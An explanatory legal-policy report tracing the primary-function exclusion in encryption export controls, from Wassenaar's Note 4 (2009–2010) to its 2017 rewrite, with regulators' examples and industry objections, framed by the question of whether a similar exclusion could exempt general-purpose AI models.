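# Primary-function exclusions in encryption export controls and their application to general-purpose AI models

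## How export controls came to cover ordinary products that use encryption

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many governments apply them to encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many products that have little to do with secrecy also use encryption, so these controls at one time covered printers, video games and cars as well as cipher equipment. A primary-function exclusion released such products from the encryption list. It applies to an item whose main purpose is something other than computing, communications, networking or information security, if the encryption only supports that purpose. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement to keep common lists of arms and sensitive civilian goods, adopted the exclusion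 in December 2009, and the United States added it to its regulations in June 2010.

### Control lists and what follows from them

Wassenaar's civilian list covers "dual-use" items, which Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* describes as things designed for commercial applications that could also serve significant military purposes. A typical example is a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles. The participating states drew up their first lists in 1996 and revise them by consensus at annual meetings. The lists have no legal force of their own, so each state has to enact them. Canada puts the cryptography entries in Category 5 of its own dual-use list, and its export officials administer them together with the national cryptologic agency. The United States uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of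 Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

The EAR contain the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories numbered 0 to 9. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item*, the first character gives the category, the letter after it gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the entry. In 5A002, the main entry for encryption equipment, 5 is the category for telecommunications and information security and A stands for equipment. The matching entries are 5D002 for software and 5E002 for technology, meaning technical know-how. The list also covers much more mundane items, such as police helmets and shields (0A979), an example from the International Trade Administration.

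Category 5, Part 2 of the control list covers encryption. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, most of the entries in that part, including 5A002, come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the United States added a few less restrictive ones on its own, such as 5A992.c.

Under *Encryption items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) section of the EAR on licensing, an exporter needs a licence to send a 5A002 product anywhere except Canada. In practice, most encryption products are exported under License Exception ENC, which replaces the individual licence for exporters who meet its conditions. The conditions are stricter for more sensitive products. For an ordinary product, the maker works out the classification itself and sends BIS a report once a year. For network infrastructure, cryptographic chips or forensic tools, BIS's text of the exception requires a formal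 classification request and a 30-day wait, and some of these products also require sales reports twice a year. A few exports still need an individual licence. For example, BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) added a licence requirement, for national security reasons, that applies when government customers outside a group of favoured countries buy encryption products that can attack or disrupt networks.

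An item that falls outside Category 5, Part 2 is still subject to the EAR, and its exporter has to check the other categories. In the 2010 rule's examples, the exporter would evaluate a camera system that incorporates encryption under Category 6 and chemical analysis software under Category 2. A refrigerator with encryption matches no entry in any category, so it is classified as EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list. EAR99 goods usually need no licence, but they may need one for a forbidden use, a restricted customer or a destination of concern.

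### Why governments controlled encryption

Encryption can hide the plans of enemies and criminals, and it can prevent intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of cryptography policy, drew on talks with senior US officials and found two aims behind the controls. The first was to slow the spread of strong encryption, although intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept and read foreign traffic would shrink in the long run. The second was to oversee the industry. Any US company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad had to approach the government, which learned in detail how the product worked and could influence what reached the world market. The review was therefore useful to the government even when it ended in approval.

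For most of this period, US law treated encryption as a weapon. It was on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers, rather than the Commerce list. The State Department could take as long as it needed to review an export application and could refuse it on grounds as broad as the national interest. The Commerce Department had 120 days and much narrower grounds for refusal, and it usually reviewed a product only once.

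The munitions entry covered cryptographic systems and software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so coverage depended on what a product could do. When an exporter appealed in the mid-1990s over a disk of cryptographic software, the Department of State ruled that the entry applied because someone could use the software to keep information secret. The government even claimed control over products that contained no cryptography but had a socket where a user could plug it in, although the National Research Council pointed out that the regulations did not mention such products.

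A capability test this broad needed exceptions, and the government added them piecemeal. Until 1983 every export of cryptography required its own licence. By 1990 the government had moved products that could only verify a user's identity or detect tampering, without hiding any content, to Commerce's jurisdiction. In 1992 it did the same for mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, decrypted a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers.

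Banking products, by contrast, could leave the munitions list whatever the strength of their encryption, if their makers specifically intended them for use only in banking or money transactions. This purpose test long predated the 2009 exclusion. It worked because banks were then the main customers for encryption and their business was easy to recognise. The National Research Council expected "banking" to become harder to define as electronic commerce put financial details into routine messages between shops, manufacturers and customers.

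### The transfer of 1996

President Clinton ordered the move to the Commerce list on 15 November 1996. His *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (Clinton, 1996) gave three reasons: people increasingly used encryption for legitimate privacy outside the military, the market for it mattered to the US economy, and Commerce could run the controls without harming national security. Encryption specifically designed or adapted for military applications stayed on the munitions list. The change took effect on 30 December, and the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) stated that the decision decontrolled none of the items.

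*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), required a licence for all destinations except Canada, with case-by-case review. Mass-market software could qualify for lighter controls after a one-time review. Firms could also export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to building "key recovery" systems, which would let officials with legal authority read the encrypted data. The scheme had little effect, and BIS deleted its licence exception in 2008 as obsolete.

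The 1996 move changed which agency made the decisions, and how, much more than which products they covered. The capability test stayed almost the same. Clinton directed that encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, be treated as a product rather than as technical information, because it was controlled for its capacity to encrypt and not for any ideas it might convey. As a result, the regulations covered encryption code on a diskette but not the same code in a printed book. Clinton also ruled out an argument that Commerce's rules normally allow, that a control is pointless when buyers can get a comparable product from another country.

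### How printers and games came under the rule

Export controls were already causing problems for products with only a little encryption before the transfer. Kerberos, a program that verifies the identity of users on a network, could also encrypt their connections, though only a small amount of its code did this. According to the National Research Council, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all of its cryptographic code, including the code that verified identities, to avoid the export rules. One company told the Council that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product because of the hurdles it expected, although encryption was a minor part of that product too.

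Over the next decade encryption became a routine component of products that connect to a network or protect paid content. The criteria for Category 5, Part 2 did not distinguish these products from cipher machines. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items*, guidance from around the time of the 2010 rule, an item could count as an encryption item even if the operating system, an outside library or a separate processor did the encrypting. It could also count if it contained encryption that it never used. On that reading, a game that relied on a computer's built-in software to open a secure connection was an encryption item, and so was a printer that accepted encrypted documents.

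Most such products did not need an individual licence. But before the reforms, the maker of a typical encryption product had to submit it for a technical review and wait 30 days before exporting it, and many makers then had to report their sales twice a year. Specific exclusions moved some products, such as certain pay-television receivers and equipment whose encryption only enforced copy protection, to a less restrictive entry that was still in Category 5, Part 2.

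The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed controls on the remaining products in two steps. In October 2008, *Encryption Simplification* (2008) introduced the term "ancillary cryptography" for these products and exempted them from review and reporting, because BIS saw no need for the government to examine their encryption. They still stayed on the control list. BIS estimated that the whole 2008 package would save the public only about $14,000 a year in paperwork, not counting any sales firms lost while they waited for review. The 2010 rule then adopted Wassenaar's exclusion, Note 4, and removed the products from Category 5, Part 2 completely. BIS had concluded that the encryption in such items was not a national security concern. Its examples included games, printing, household appliances, factory machinery and automotive systems.

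A product that uses encryption can now avoid the full controls in three main ways. The first is through wide retail sale. Under the mass-market note (Note 3), a qualifying product moves from 5A002 or 5D002 to a less restrictive entry because of how it is sold, although classification and reporting duties still apply in most cases, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*. The second is through publication, since encryption source code that is open to the public can fall outside the EAR. A new product does not gain that status merely by incorporating published code, according to the bureau's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*. The third, having a different primary function, is the one that matters for the comparison with AI, because it depends on what a product is for, not how its maker distributes it.

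### General-purpose AI models

The AI models discussed here are programs that get their behaviour from training on data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together with the code that runs them make up the working model. Weights can be stored and copied like any other file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and often train it further, without involving the developer.

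A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and its developer did not build it for one application. The same model might translate a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Some of its abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon, may be hazardous capabilities, meaning they could contribute to serious harm. The underlying skill often has an ordinary use. For example, a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it.

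The encryption exclusion does not cover every product with an innocent purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* excludes a vending machine that sends encrypted messages when it runs out of soda, because the machine's purpose is to sell drinks, but it includes an ordinary laptop with encryption, because the laptop's main function is general-purpose computing. This limit poses a difficulty for AI developers, since the United States has applied export controls to some AI models. A developer could respond to those controls much as a printer maker might have responded to the encryption rules, by arguing that the model exists for everyday work and the hazardous capabilities merely come with it.

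Could a rule like the encryption exclusion exempt general-purpose AI models on the ground that their hazardous uses are incidental to their main purpose? If not, does the same reasoning support a narrower exemption for particular products built on such models, or for specialised or less capable models?

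## The text of the primary-function exclusion, from 2008 to the present

The exclusion has had three wordings. The United States wrote the first by itself in 2008, the Wassenaar states agreed on the second in 2009, and the United States adopted the third, a rewrite, in 2017. All three exclude much the same products. The differences matter mainly for a product that has several uses or contains a component more sensitive than the rest.

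### Ancillary cryptography in 2008

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) defined "ancillary cryptography" as the use of cryptography by items "not primarily useful for" computing, communications, networking or information security. Networking included operating, administering and managing a network.

A note to the definition gave examples of products "specially designed and limited to" their purposes. That phrase is stricter than the definition, since a product can be mainly useful for one purpose without being limited to it. But the phrase appeared only in the examples, so a product mainly useful for printing presumably still qualified even if it could do a little else.

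BIS specified that the category had no limit on key length or wireless range. The same 2008 rule created another exemption for short-range wireless links, such as those in headsets and keyboards. This exemption capped the range at 30 metres and allowed only published or commercial cryptographic standards, but it did not depend on what the product was for. BIS therefore used a purpose test for some products and a capability test for others in the same rule.

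### The conditions of Note 4

The 2008 rule had left products with ancillary cryptography on the encryption list. Note 4, which the Bureau of Industry and Security brought into US law on 25 June 2010, removed them. The note appeared at the start of Category 5, Part 2 and applied to every entry in that part. It also incorporated three older exclusions from 5A002.

An item that used cryptography had to meet three conditions, labelled a, b and c. Condition a concerned its primary function, which BIS explained as its obvious or main purpose. That function could not be any of these four:

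1. information security, which the EAR define broadly as the means of keeping information or communications accessible, confidential and intact;
2. being a computer, a class that includes operating systems and computer parts;
3. sending, receiving or storing information;
4. networking, including the running and management of networks.

A product met this condition if its main purpose was not on the list. Its maker did not have to show that it was harmless or that it belonged to an approved class. The phrase "primary function or set of functions" also allowed for products with more than one main purpose.

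The 2008 definition did not mention storage, but BIS described the scope of Note 4 as "coextensive" with that of ancillary cryptography. BIS had presumably treated storage as part of computing or communications all along.

The third function had four exceptions. An item could send, receive or store information in support of entertainment, mass commercial broadcasts, digital rights management (technology that stops people copying films, music or software) or the management of medical records. Without these exceptions, televisions and hospital records systems would have failed condition a, because their primary function is to receive or store information. The exceptions for broadcasting and copy protection probably descend from the older exclusions for pay-television receivers and copy-protected products. The exceptions applied only to the third function, so a general-purpose computer bought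 for watching films still failed condition a because it was a computer.

Condition b, the supporting condition, required the cryptography to be limited to supporting the item's primary function. A product with an acceptable primary function could therefore fail this condition because of a single use of encryption for another purpose.

Condition c required the exporter to give its own government details of the item on request, to let officials check whether the item met the first two conditions. Unlike sellers of most mass-market products, the exporter did not have to file anything in advance, so it could decide for itself that the item qualified without the government ever learning of it.

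Note 4 did not require that the product be hard to convert to another use, although the drafters included such a requirement in a separate exclusion for smart cards made for use in Note 4 equipment. That exclusion applied only if nobody could reprogram the card for any other purpose.

### Note 4 as a formula

The conditions fit into one logical statement. For a given item that uses cryptography, let:

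- I mean that its primary function is information security;
- C mean that its primary function is to be a computer;
- T mean that its primary function is to send, receive or store information;
- E mean that it does so in support of entertainment, mass broadcasting, digital rights management or medical records;
- N mean that its primary function is networking;
- S mean that its cryptography only supports its primary function;
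- D mean that the exporter will supply details on request.

Note 4 then comes to this:

Excluded = (NOT I) AND (NOT C) AND (NOT N) AND NOT (T AND NOT E) AND S AND D

A digital video recorder is one of the examples on BIS's list. Its main purpose is neither security nor networking, and people don't buy it as a general computer, although it contains a processor and a disk. I, C and N are therefore all false. T is true because the recorder stores information, but E is also true because that information is television programmes for entertainment, so (T AND NOT E) is false. If the recorder encrypts its recordings only to prevent copying, S is true. If the maker will also answer questions from officials, D is true, and the encryption list does not cover the recorder.

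Suppose the maker instead sells the same box as a backup drive for office files. E becomes false, (T AND NOT E) becomes true, and the drive stays on the list, even if the encryption algorithm is identical. Or suppose the box remains a video recorder but the maker adds encrypted video calls. Its main purpose has not changed, but some of its encryption now protects conversations, so S is false and the exclusion no longer applies. This matches BIS's examples, which include video recording and playback but expressly leave out videoconferencing.

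### Why BIS released these products

BIS's stated reason was that it had found the items "not to be of national security concern due to their encryption functionality". This finding covers only the encryption in a product. The product could still be dangerous for some other reason, so BIS told exporters to check the other categories of the control list as well.

BIS did not publish an argument or evidence for this finding, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct from the general aim of keeping enemies and criminals from hiding their plans. Encryption that only protects print jobs, or stops people copying a film, is of little use for hiding plans. Condition a kept controls on the products in which people store and exchange private information, and the supporting condition dealt with other kinds of products that had a secure channel built in.

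If this reconstruction is right, printers were released from export controls because their purpose limited what anyone could do with their encryption, not merely because that purpose was innocent. An AI exemption based on the same reasoning would need a similar finding that the product's purpose limits what anyone can do with the hazardous capability inside it.

### The rewrite of 2017

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) removed Note 4 from the US list on 15 August 2017. The change is easy to misdate to 2016 because BIS reorganised the same part of the list in September of that year, and the Wassenaar states agreed on the new wording that December.

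The September rule (Federal Register, 2016) made only an editorial change to Note 4, in how it cited "Category 5, part 2". In larger changes, BIS moved products for defeating encryption out of 5A002 into a new entry, 5A004, and moved some non-cryptographic security products into another, 5A003. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Issues Changes to US Encryption Related Export Controls*, BIS called those changes a "minor relaxation" and considered the scope of the controls relatively unchanged.

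The 2017 rule turned the exclusion around. Note 4 had described what was off the list, whereas the new paragraph 5A002.a describes what is on it. An item has to pass three preliminary tests before its function matters at all:

- It uses "cryptography for data confidentiality", a new term that leaves out several uses of cryptography, such as verifying a user's identity, signing a document digitally or detecting changes to data.
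- Its keys are longer than 56 bits, or an equivalent length for other kinds of algorithm, such as 512 bits for RSA. Ordinary web encryption uses keys of at least 128 bits, so almost any modern product passes this test.
- The encryption is ready to use. If it is dormant until the supplier unlocks it by a secure method, the item is not yet within 5A002.a.

An item that passes all three tests is on the list if it fits one of four paragraphs. Paragraph a.1 covers items with information security as a primary function, a.2 covers digital communication and networking systems, and a.3 covers computers and other items with information storage or processing as a primary function. Paragraph a.4 covers some of the remaining items, where the encryption serves a secondary function. The software entry, 5D002, follows the equipment entry, so the same tests apply to programs.

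5A002 does not seem to have a paragraph a.5. In April 2026, the online guidance of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the heading "5A002 a.1-a.5", but BIS described only four paragraphs under it. An earlier copy, BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.4*, begins with the same text, so the "a.5" is probably an error in the heading.

Every part of Note 4 has a counterpart in the new text, though often in different words:

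| Note 4 (2010) | Where it went in 2017 | What changed in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | a.1 | It is enough for this to be "a" primary function |
| Computers and operating systems | a.3, with operating systems also in 5D002 | Adds other items that mainly process information |
| Sending and receiving information | a.2 | Becomes "digital communication" |
| Storing information | a.3 | Little |
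| Networking | a.2 | No longer mentions primary function |
| Exceptions for entertainment, broadcasting, digital rights management and medical records | Definition of "cryptography for data confidentiality" | Apply to the use of the encryption, not the purpose of the item |
| Supporting condition | a.4 | Adds a second requirement before an item is on the list |
| Details on request | Note 1 to 5A002.a | A separate duty, no longer a condition of the exclusion |

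The placement of "sending and receiving" in this table is partly a guess. Clif Burns, who advises exporters, compared the old and new texts in *BIS Implements Wassenaar's Note 4 Amendment* (Export Law Blog, 2017). He found clear successors for the other listed functions but could only assume that email and file-transfer programs now came under "digital communication" in a.2.

A further note to 5A002.a lists nine exclusions that do not depend on the four paragraphs. One is the old exclusion for banking equipment, and another covers some general-purpose computers and servers. A computer qualifies if it uses only published or commercial cryptographic standards and if, for example, the encryption is an integral part of a mass-market processor. General-purpose computers are therefore listed by default under a.3, but some are excluded because their encryption is standard and widely available, regardless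 of their purpose.

### Encryption that serves a secondary function

Paragraph a.4 replaced the supporting condition. It applies only to an item that a.1 to a.3 do not cover, such as a vehicle or a household appliance. The exporter determines whether each use of encryption supports the item's main purpose or another function. If it supports another function, the exporter classifies the component or program that does the encrypting as if it were a standalone product. If that component or program belongs in 5A002, 5D002 or one of three related entries, the whole item goes into 5A002.

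BIS gives two examples, both of products that a.4 does not cover. The first is a car with a built-in mobile telephone, which is the only part of the car that performs strong encryption. The car meets the first half of a.4 because secure calls are a secondary function of a car. It does not meet the second half because the telephone on its own would qualify as a mass-market product, classified under 5A992.c rather than 5A002. The second example is an exercise bike with a web browser. Secure browsing is secondary to exercise, but the browser on its own would be mass-market software under 5D992.c, so a.4 does not cover the bike either.

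BIS gives no example of a product that a.4 covers. Burns gave one, the shoe phone from the television comedy *Get Smart*. The shoe's main purpose is walking, and the encryption supports its secondary function of talking. If the phone used non-standard cryptography and would therefore be on the list on its own, the shoe would be on the list too.

The paragraph does not apply when the encryption supports the item's main purpose. For example, a vending machine that reports its stock through a general-purpose encryption chip would be outside 5A002.a, because reporting stock helps it to sell drinks. An exporter who shipped the chip separately would have to classify it under 5A002, because BIS presumes that 5A002.a covers components that provide the means of information security.

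### Whether the rewrite changed the scope

In guidance on the new text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the change "does not impact the scope of Note 4". BIS described the change accurately in the 2017 rule itself, where it wrote that the scope stayed the same "except certain non-primary function uses of encryption are now excluded".

Under Note 4, a product whose main purpose is not a listed one lost the exclusion if any of its encryption served a secondary function (that is, if S was false in the formula for Note 4). Under the 2017 text, such a product is on the list only if S is false and the component doing that encryption would also be on the list by itself. On a literal reading, the car with the telephone failed Note 4 because the telephone's encryption had nothing to do with driving, so the car would have needed some other exclusion. It now falls outside 5A002.a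 without one. The video recorder with encrypted calls also falls outside 5A002.a, provided that the calling software is an ordinary mass-market program.

This change favours exporters, but relaxing the old supporting condition may have released few products from control. Burns thought the condition had "never seemed to apply to much of anything". BIS estimated the effect of many other changes in the 2017 rule on licence applications, but gave no estimate in its discussion of this one.

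Practitioners were sceptical of the claim that nothing had changed. Burns asked why anyone would rewrite a rule just to leave it as it was, and expected the new version to be harder to explain to clients. When a reader asked what would happen to operating systems that BIS had already classified as mass-market products, Burns thought they would keep that status but said BIS could have been clearer. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Time to Review Your Encryption Classifications* (2017), called the replacement of Note 4 the biggest change in the rule and said many companies would have to review their classifications. Such a review may leave a classification unchanged, however, and neither Burns nor Kelley Drye named a real product that had moved onto the list.

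The wording also changed in three places that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not present as changes of scope. First, the exceptions for entertainment and the other listed uses depended on the item's purpose in Note 4, but are now part of the definition of the encryption that counts. Later BIS guidance confirms that a product whose cryptography is limited to those uses is not in 5A002.a. For example, a tablet computer whose only encryption decrypts films would not have qualified for the exclusion under Note 4, because its main purpose is computing. Its purpose is irrelevant under the new text, since none of its encryption counts. Few real tablets are so limited, so the change matters more for the logic of the rule than for trade.

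Another change disadvantages exporters. Note 4 removed an item from the whole of Category 5, Part 2, but the function tests in the 2017 text apply only to 5A002.a. An item that falls outside 5A002.a under those tests may still be controlled by another entry in that part, such as 5A002.c, which covers quantum cryptography, a way of agreeing on secret keys by measuring particles. A factory machine that used quantum cryptography to protect its own control signals could have relied on Note 4, but the tests in 5A002.a do not exempt it from 5A002.c.

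On paper, the most far-reaching change is the word "processing" in a.3. Note 4 listed computers, and the new text adds any other item that has information processing as a primary function. Much software does nothing but process information, so a literal reading of a.3 would cover programs for economic forecasting or scientific simulation. But current guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still places forecasting and simulation tools outside a.1 to a.4, along with software for managing supply chains. In practice, the scope of a.3 depends less on the word "processing" than on how specifically BIS describes a program's purpose.

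## How regulators decide what an item's primary function is

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes an item's "primary function" as its obvious or main purpose, and also as the function "which is not there to support other functions". BIS presents these descriptions as equivalent, and for many products they do identify the same function.

The soda vending machine is the standard example. The UK Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2018/03* (2018), which the British government has since withdrawn as out of date, explains it in the most detail. Taking payment and managing stock both help the machine supply drinks, which supports no further task and is also what anyone would say the machine is for. The encryption helps it supply drinks too, by protecting a message that gets the machine refilled. Supplying drinks is not one of the listed functions, so the machine is outside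 5A002.a.

The two descriptions give different answers for the car with a built-in telephone. Driving is the car's obvious purpose. But the telephone does not help the car drive, so if a primary function is one that does not support any other, the car has two. BIS nevertheless calls the telephone a non-primary function, and it treats the web browser on the exercise bike the same way.

BIS says that a general-purpose laptop's main function is general-purpose computing. One could argue instead that computing supports other functions, such as writing letters, playing games or doing accounts, in which case the laptop has either no primary function or as many as it has programs.

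In all these cases, BIS's answer follows the item's obvious purpose. Asking which functions support which others is a good way to find out what a piece of encryption is for, but that alone does not identify the item's primary function.

### Design, use, capability and marketing

An item's primary function is easy to confuse with its designer's intent, its most common use, its capabilities or its marketing. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a child's laptop for literacy lessons, which it says is outside 5A002.a because its makers designed it with a set of functions for one end use. The designer meant the laptop to teach reading, but some children might mostly use it to draw, its processor could probably run many other programs if someone removed the restrictions, and a shop might advertise it as a "first computer".

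Design is therefore the closest of the four to BIS's test, but BIS judges design by the product's features, such as a secure connection that reaches only one website. BIS never refers to a designer's private intentions, and an exporter who relied on them without matching features would have little evidence to show an official.

BIS tells exporters to consider the main purpose that the vending machine "would be used for", which means the expected use of that kind of machine. The guidance does not require a maker to tally how its customers actually use it.

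A product's capabilities determine whether its exporter has to consider the encryption list. Global Affairs Canada gives the example of a general-purpose processing card that contains a chip with encryption circuits. The card never uses those circuits, but its maker still has to assess it against the list. When the exporter then works out the product's primary function, the limits on its capabilities matter more than the capabilities themselves. An ordinary laptop could teach reading just as well as the literacy laptop, but it can also do many things the literacy laptop can't.

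BIS does not mention advertising or sales channels in its examples of primary function. Those factors are relevant to the mass-market note, for which Canadian officials ask applicants for sales figures, their marketing strategy and copies of catalogues. BIS does not make marketing the test of primary function, though it could still be evidence of a product's "obvious" purpose.

### Laptops, chips and apps

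The guidance contains three pairs of similar products that BIS classifies differently:

| On the encryption list | Outside 5A002.a | The limit that BIS mentions |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose laptop | Child's laptop for literacy lessons | Reaches only one specified website |
| Wi-Fi chip for mobile phones | Chip for a utility meter | Connects securely only with specific meter readers |
| Chat app | App for a local car repair shop | Carries messages only about repairs and maintenance |

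Both products in each pair encrypt communications, but BIS keeps the one with a general set of features on the list and removes the one that serves a single application. It does not compare their algorithms or key lengths. BIS is less sure about the meter chip, which it says "could be" outside 5A002.a, than about the literacy laptop and the repair app, which it says "would be considered" outside.

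The limits are not equally strong. The literacy laptop and the meter chip cannot connect to anything else. BIS describes no such barrier in the repair app, so a customer and a mechanic could presumably discuss anything, and the encryption would protect that conversation too. The app would be a doubtful case if BIS released only products whose purpose restricted what people could do with the encryption. Its release seems to depend on why people ordinarily have the app and on the fact that it connects them only to a mechanic.

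The repair app's classification also depends on the level at which its function is described. Technically, it sends and receives messages just as the chat app does, but it can also be described by what the messages are for, which is getting a car repaired. BIS prefers the car repair description but has no stated rule for choosing between the two, and using the technical description would reverse the result.

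A specialised product does not qualify for the exclusion if its speciality is itself one of the listed functions. Firewalls and code-breaking programs are highly specialised, but BIS lists both as examples of information security. Its list of released products includes software for scientific simulation, but not simulation tools for computing, networking or cryptanalysis. A program that simulates rivers and one that simulates computer networks might therefore be classified differently even if they encrypt their data identically.

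### The industry's objection

Computer and chip companies disputed this treatment of general-purpose products as soon as the 2010 rule appeared. BIS's *Record of Public Comments* (2010) includes a letter from TechAmerica, which represented 1,500 technology companies. TechAmerica called Note 4 "very useful" but said it did little for computing and communications firms, because computers and operating systems stayed on the list even when encryption was a minor feature.

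The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members made nearly 90 per cent of US chips, argued in its letter that adding encryption to a general-purpose chip does not change the chip's primary function. It considered "general purpose" a well-understood term for chips not customised for encryption or for secure military or government systems. The association therefore saw generality as a reason to release a product from controls, whereas BIS saw it as a reason to keep the product on the list.

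TechAmerica and the Alliance for Network Security, whose members included Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, proposed almost the same replacement for Note 4. Under it, the encryption part of the list would cover an item only if its primary function was information security and it would otherwise fall under the entries for computers, telecommunications or avionics. They warned that without such a change, the encryption entries would come to cover much of the computer and telecommunications categories, since nearly every networked device was coming to need encryption.

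Both sides could accept that encryption is not a laptop's primary function, but they disagreed about whether that should be enough to exclude it from control. The industry's proposal would have excluded practically any computer on that basis. Note 4 did not, because computing was itself a listed function, and the Wassenaar states kept this approach in 2017.

The industry correctly predicted that encryption would spread to almost everything. That spread is a good reason to think controls on ordinary encryption achieve little, but it does not show that a laptop's primary function is something other than computing. The later exclusion for some general-purpose computers therefore depends on their encryption, not their function. The chip makers had suggested something similar in 2010, when they asked BIS to release chips with standard cryptography regardless of their function.

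### Hard cases from Canada

The questions and answers from Global Affairs Canada apply Note 4 to products whose primary function is less obvious than a vending machine's. One company makes portable lights that help aircraft land at improvised airfields after disasters. An operator switches them on over a secure wireless link. The officials treat the lights and the remote controller as one system, whose purpose is to operate airfield lights, and say that Note 4 would normally release it from the encryption controls. If they had assessed the wireless link separately, they would have been assessing a communications device.

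Another exporter asks about an aeroplane with a built-in communications device that uses encryption. The aeroplane is normally not on the list because its purpose is air transport. A spare part that uses encryption needs its own assessment, however, and may be on the list, so the same radio could be subject to encryption controls when shipped separately but not when installed in an aircraft. The officials do not ask what the device in the aeroplane is for, although Note 4's condition that encryption support the primary function would be harder to meet if the device carried passengers' private calls rather than the crew's messages.

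A games company wants to export improved equipment and software for its high-capacity servers abroad, which let its customers play against one another. Note 4 would normally apply because the equipment sends information in support of entertainment, but only if the exports are specially designed for gaming. An ordinary server used to host games would presumably still be classed as a computer.

Canadian officials also limit how far an exporter can change an item's classification by packaging it with something else. In one case, a company wants to ship a secure database, which is on the control list, on the same hard drive as a simulation program, which is not. The two programs are independent, so officials classify them separately and the database remains controlled. The officials treat the airfield lights and their controller differently because the lights and controller work together.

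Software can still turn a general-purpose machine into a different item. The officials consider a mass-market computer a separate product once an encryption program makes it perform a specific function, and that product may lose the mass-market exemption. The same reasoning would explain how a cheap general-purpose laptop, locked to a reading course, could become the literacy laptop in BIS's example and leave the list.

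The Canadian document's example of electric detonators can be resolved without deciding the product's primary function. A company makes the detonators for blasting in construction. Lock boxes protect the triggers and generate keys that match pass codes on devices the operators carry. The company asks whether the mass-market note applies. The officials think this unlikely, but they add that the list entry excludes devices that use cryptography for authentication. Under BIS's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality*, authentication includes access control that encrypts no files or text beyond passwords and similar data. The lock boxes fit that description because they check who is firing the charge and keep no messages secret. The danger of explosives did not affect the officials' answer.

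British and European guidance is less helpful, apart from the vending machine example. The UK's *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018) concerns the mass-market note. The European Commission's guidance on information security items covers how to apply the mass-market exemption, according to Baker McKenzie.

### Products with several main functions

Note 4 referred to an item's "primary function or set of functions", but each of BIS's worked examples has one main purpose. They don't show how the note applied to an office machine that prints, copies and sends faxes. BIS's 2010 list of released products includes printing and reproduction, while its current guidance puts fax under communications. An exporter could have applied Note 4 to the functions as a whole, in which case the machine handles office documents and might have qualified for the exclusion. On a stricter reading, an item didn't qualify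 if any function in the set was one that Note 4 listed, so the fax function would have kept the machine on the control list.

The 2017 text supports the stricter reading for security, storage and processing, because it covers any item that has one of these as "a" primary function. The communications paragraph does not use that phrase, so the exporter of the office machine has to decide whether it is a "digital communication system". A machine that is equally a printer and a fax could plausibly be one.

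If faxing is only a secondary function, the exporter applies the more lenient rule in 5A002.a.4. The outcome can therefore depend on whether a function counts as equal or secondary, and BIS gives no measure, such as share of the price or of the time in use, for telling them apart.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

In the United States, the exporter normally decides what an item's primary function is. According to BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017), resellers can rely on a classification that the producer has published, but they have to classify the product themselves if they cannot obtain one. A developer who builds another company's encryption into a product cannot use that company's classification, because BIS wants the new product classified as a standalone item. This follows from the idea of primary function, because an encryption library and a vending machine that uses it have different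 purposes.

A company that wants certainty can ask BIS for a formal classification even when the rules do not require one, and it can support its request with a technical data sheet or a letter of explanation.

The company's own account of the product is thus the main evidence, at least at first. ICPA's *Encryption Survey for Export Classification* (2019), a form from an association of trade compliance professionals, illustrates how this works inside a company. The respondent first states what the product is designed to do, then provides a data sheet or specification, which can be a draft and should be in layman's terms if possible. The respondent then ticks a box to indicate whether the product's primary purpose is to provide information security. An engineer or product manager could answer these opening questions without testing the product or finding out what customers do with it.

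Some exporters still wanted formal classifications from BIS after the law stopped requiring them. In 2010 TechAmerica told BIS that exporters were reluctant to rely on their suppliers' self-classifications, for fear of breaking the rules, and demanded BIS classifications even for minor components.

### What a narrow description is worth

A company that can describe its product as a car-repair tool and not a messaging app avoids the duties that come with the encryption list. These duties are light for the least sensitive products. Under the 2010 rule, the yearly report gave each product's name, model number, manufacturer, classification, the authorisation used, and a product type chosen by the company from 49 options. The company avoids more if its product would otherwise need a 30-day review, or a licence for sale to some foreign governments.

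The US classification can also cause problems abroad. In its 2010 comments, Cisco complained that products under 5A002 or 5D002 needed a licence to pass through Hong Kong, Singapore or the United Kingdom, even when US rules treated them almost the same as mass-market goods. The chip makers reported that many countries based their own encryption controls on the US classification but did not recognise the US licence exceptions. For some companies, getting a product off the encryption list may therefore have helped more abroad than in the United States.

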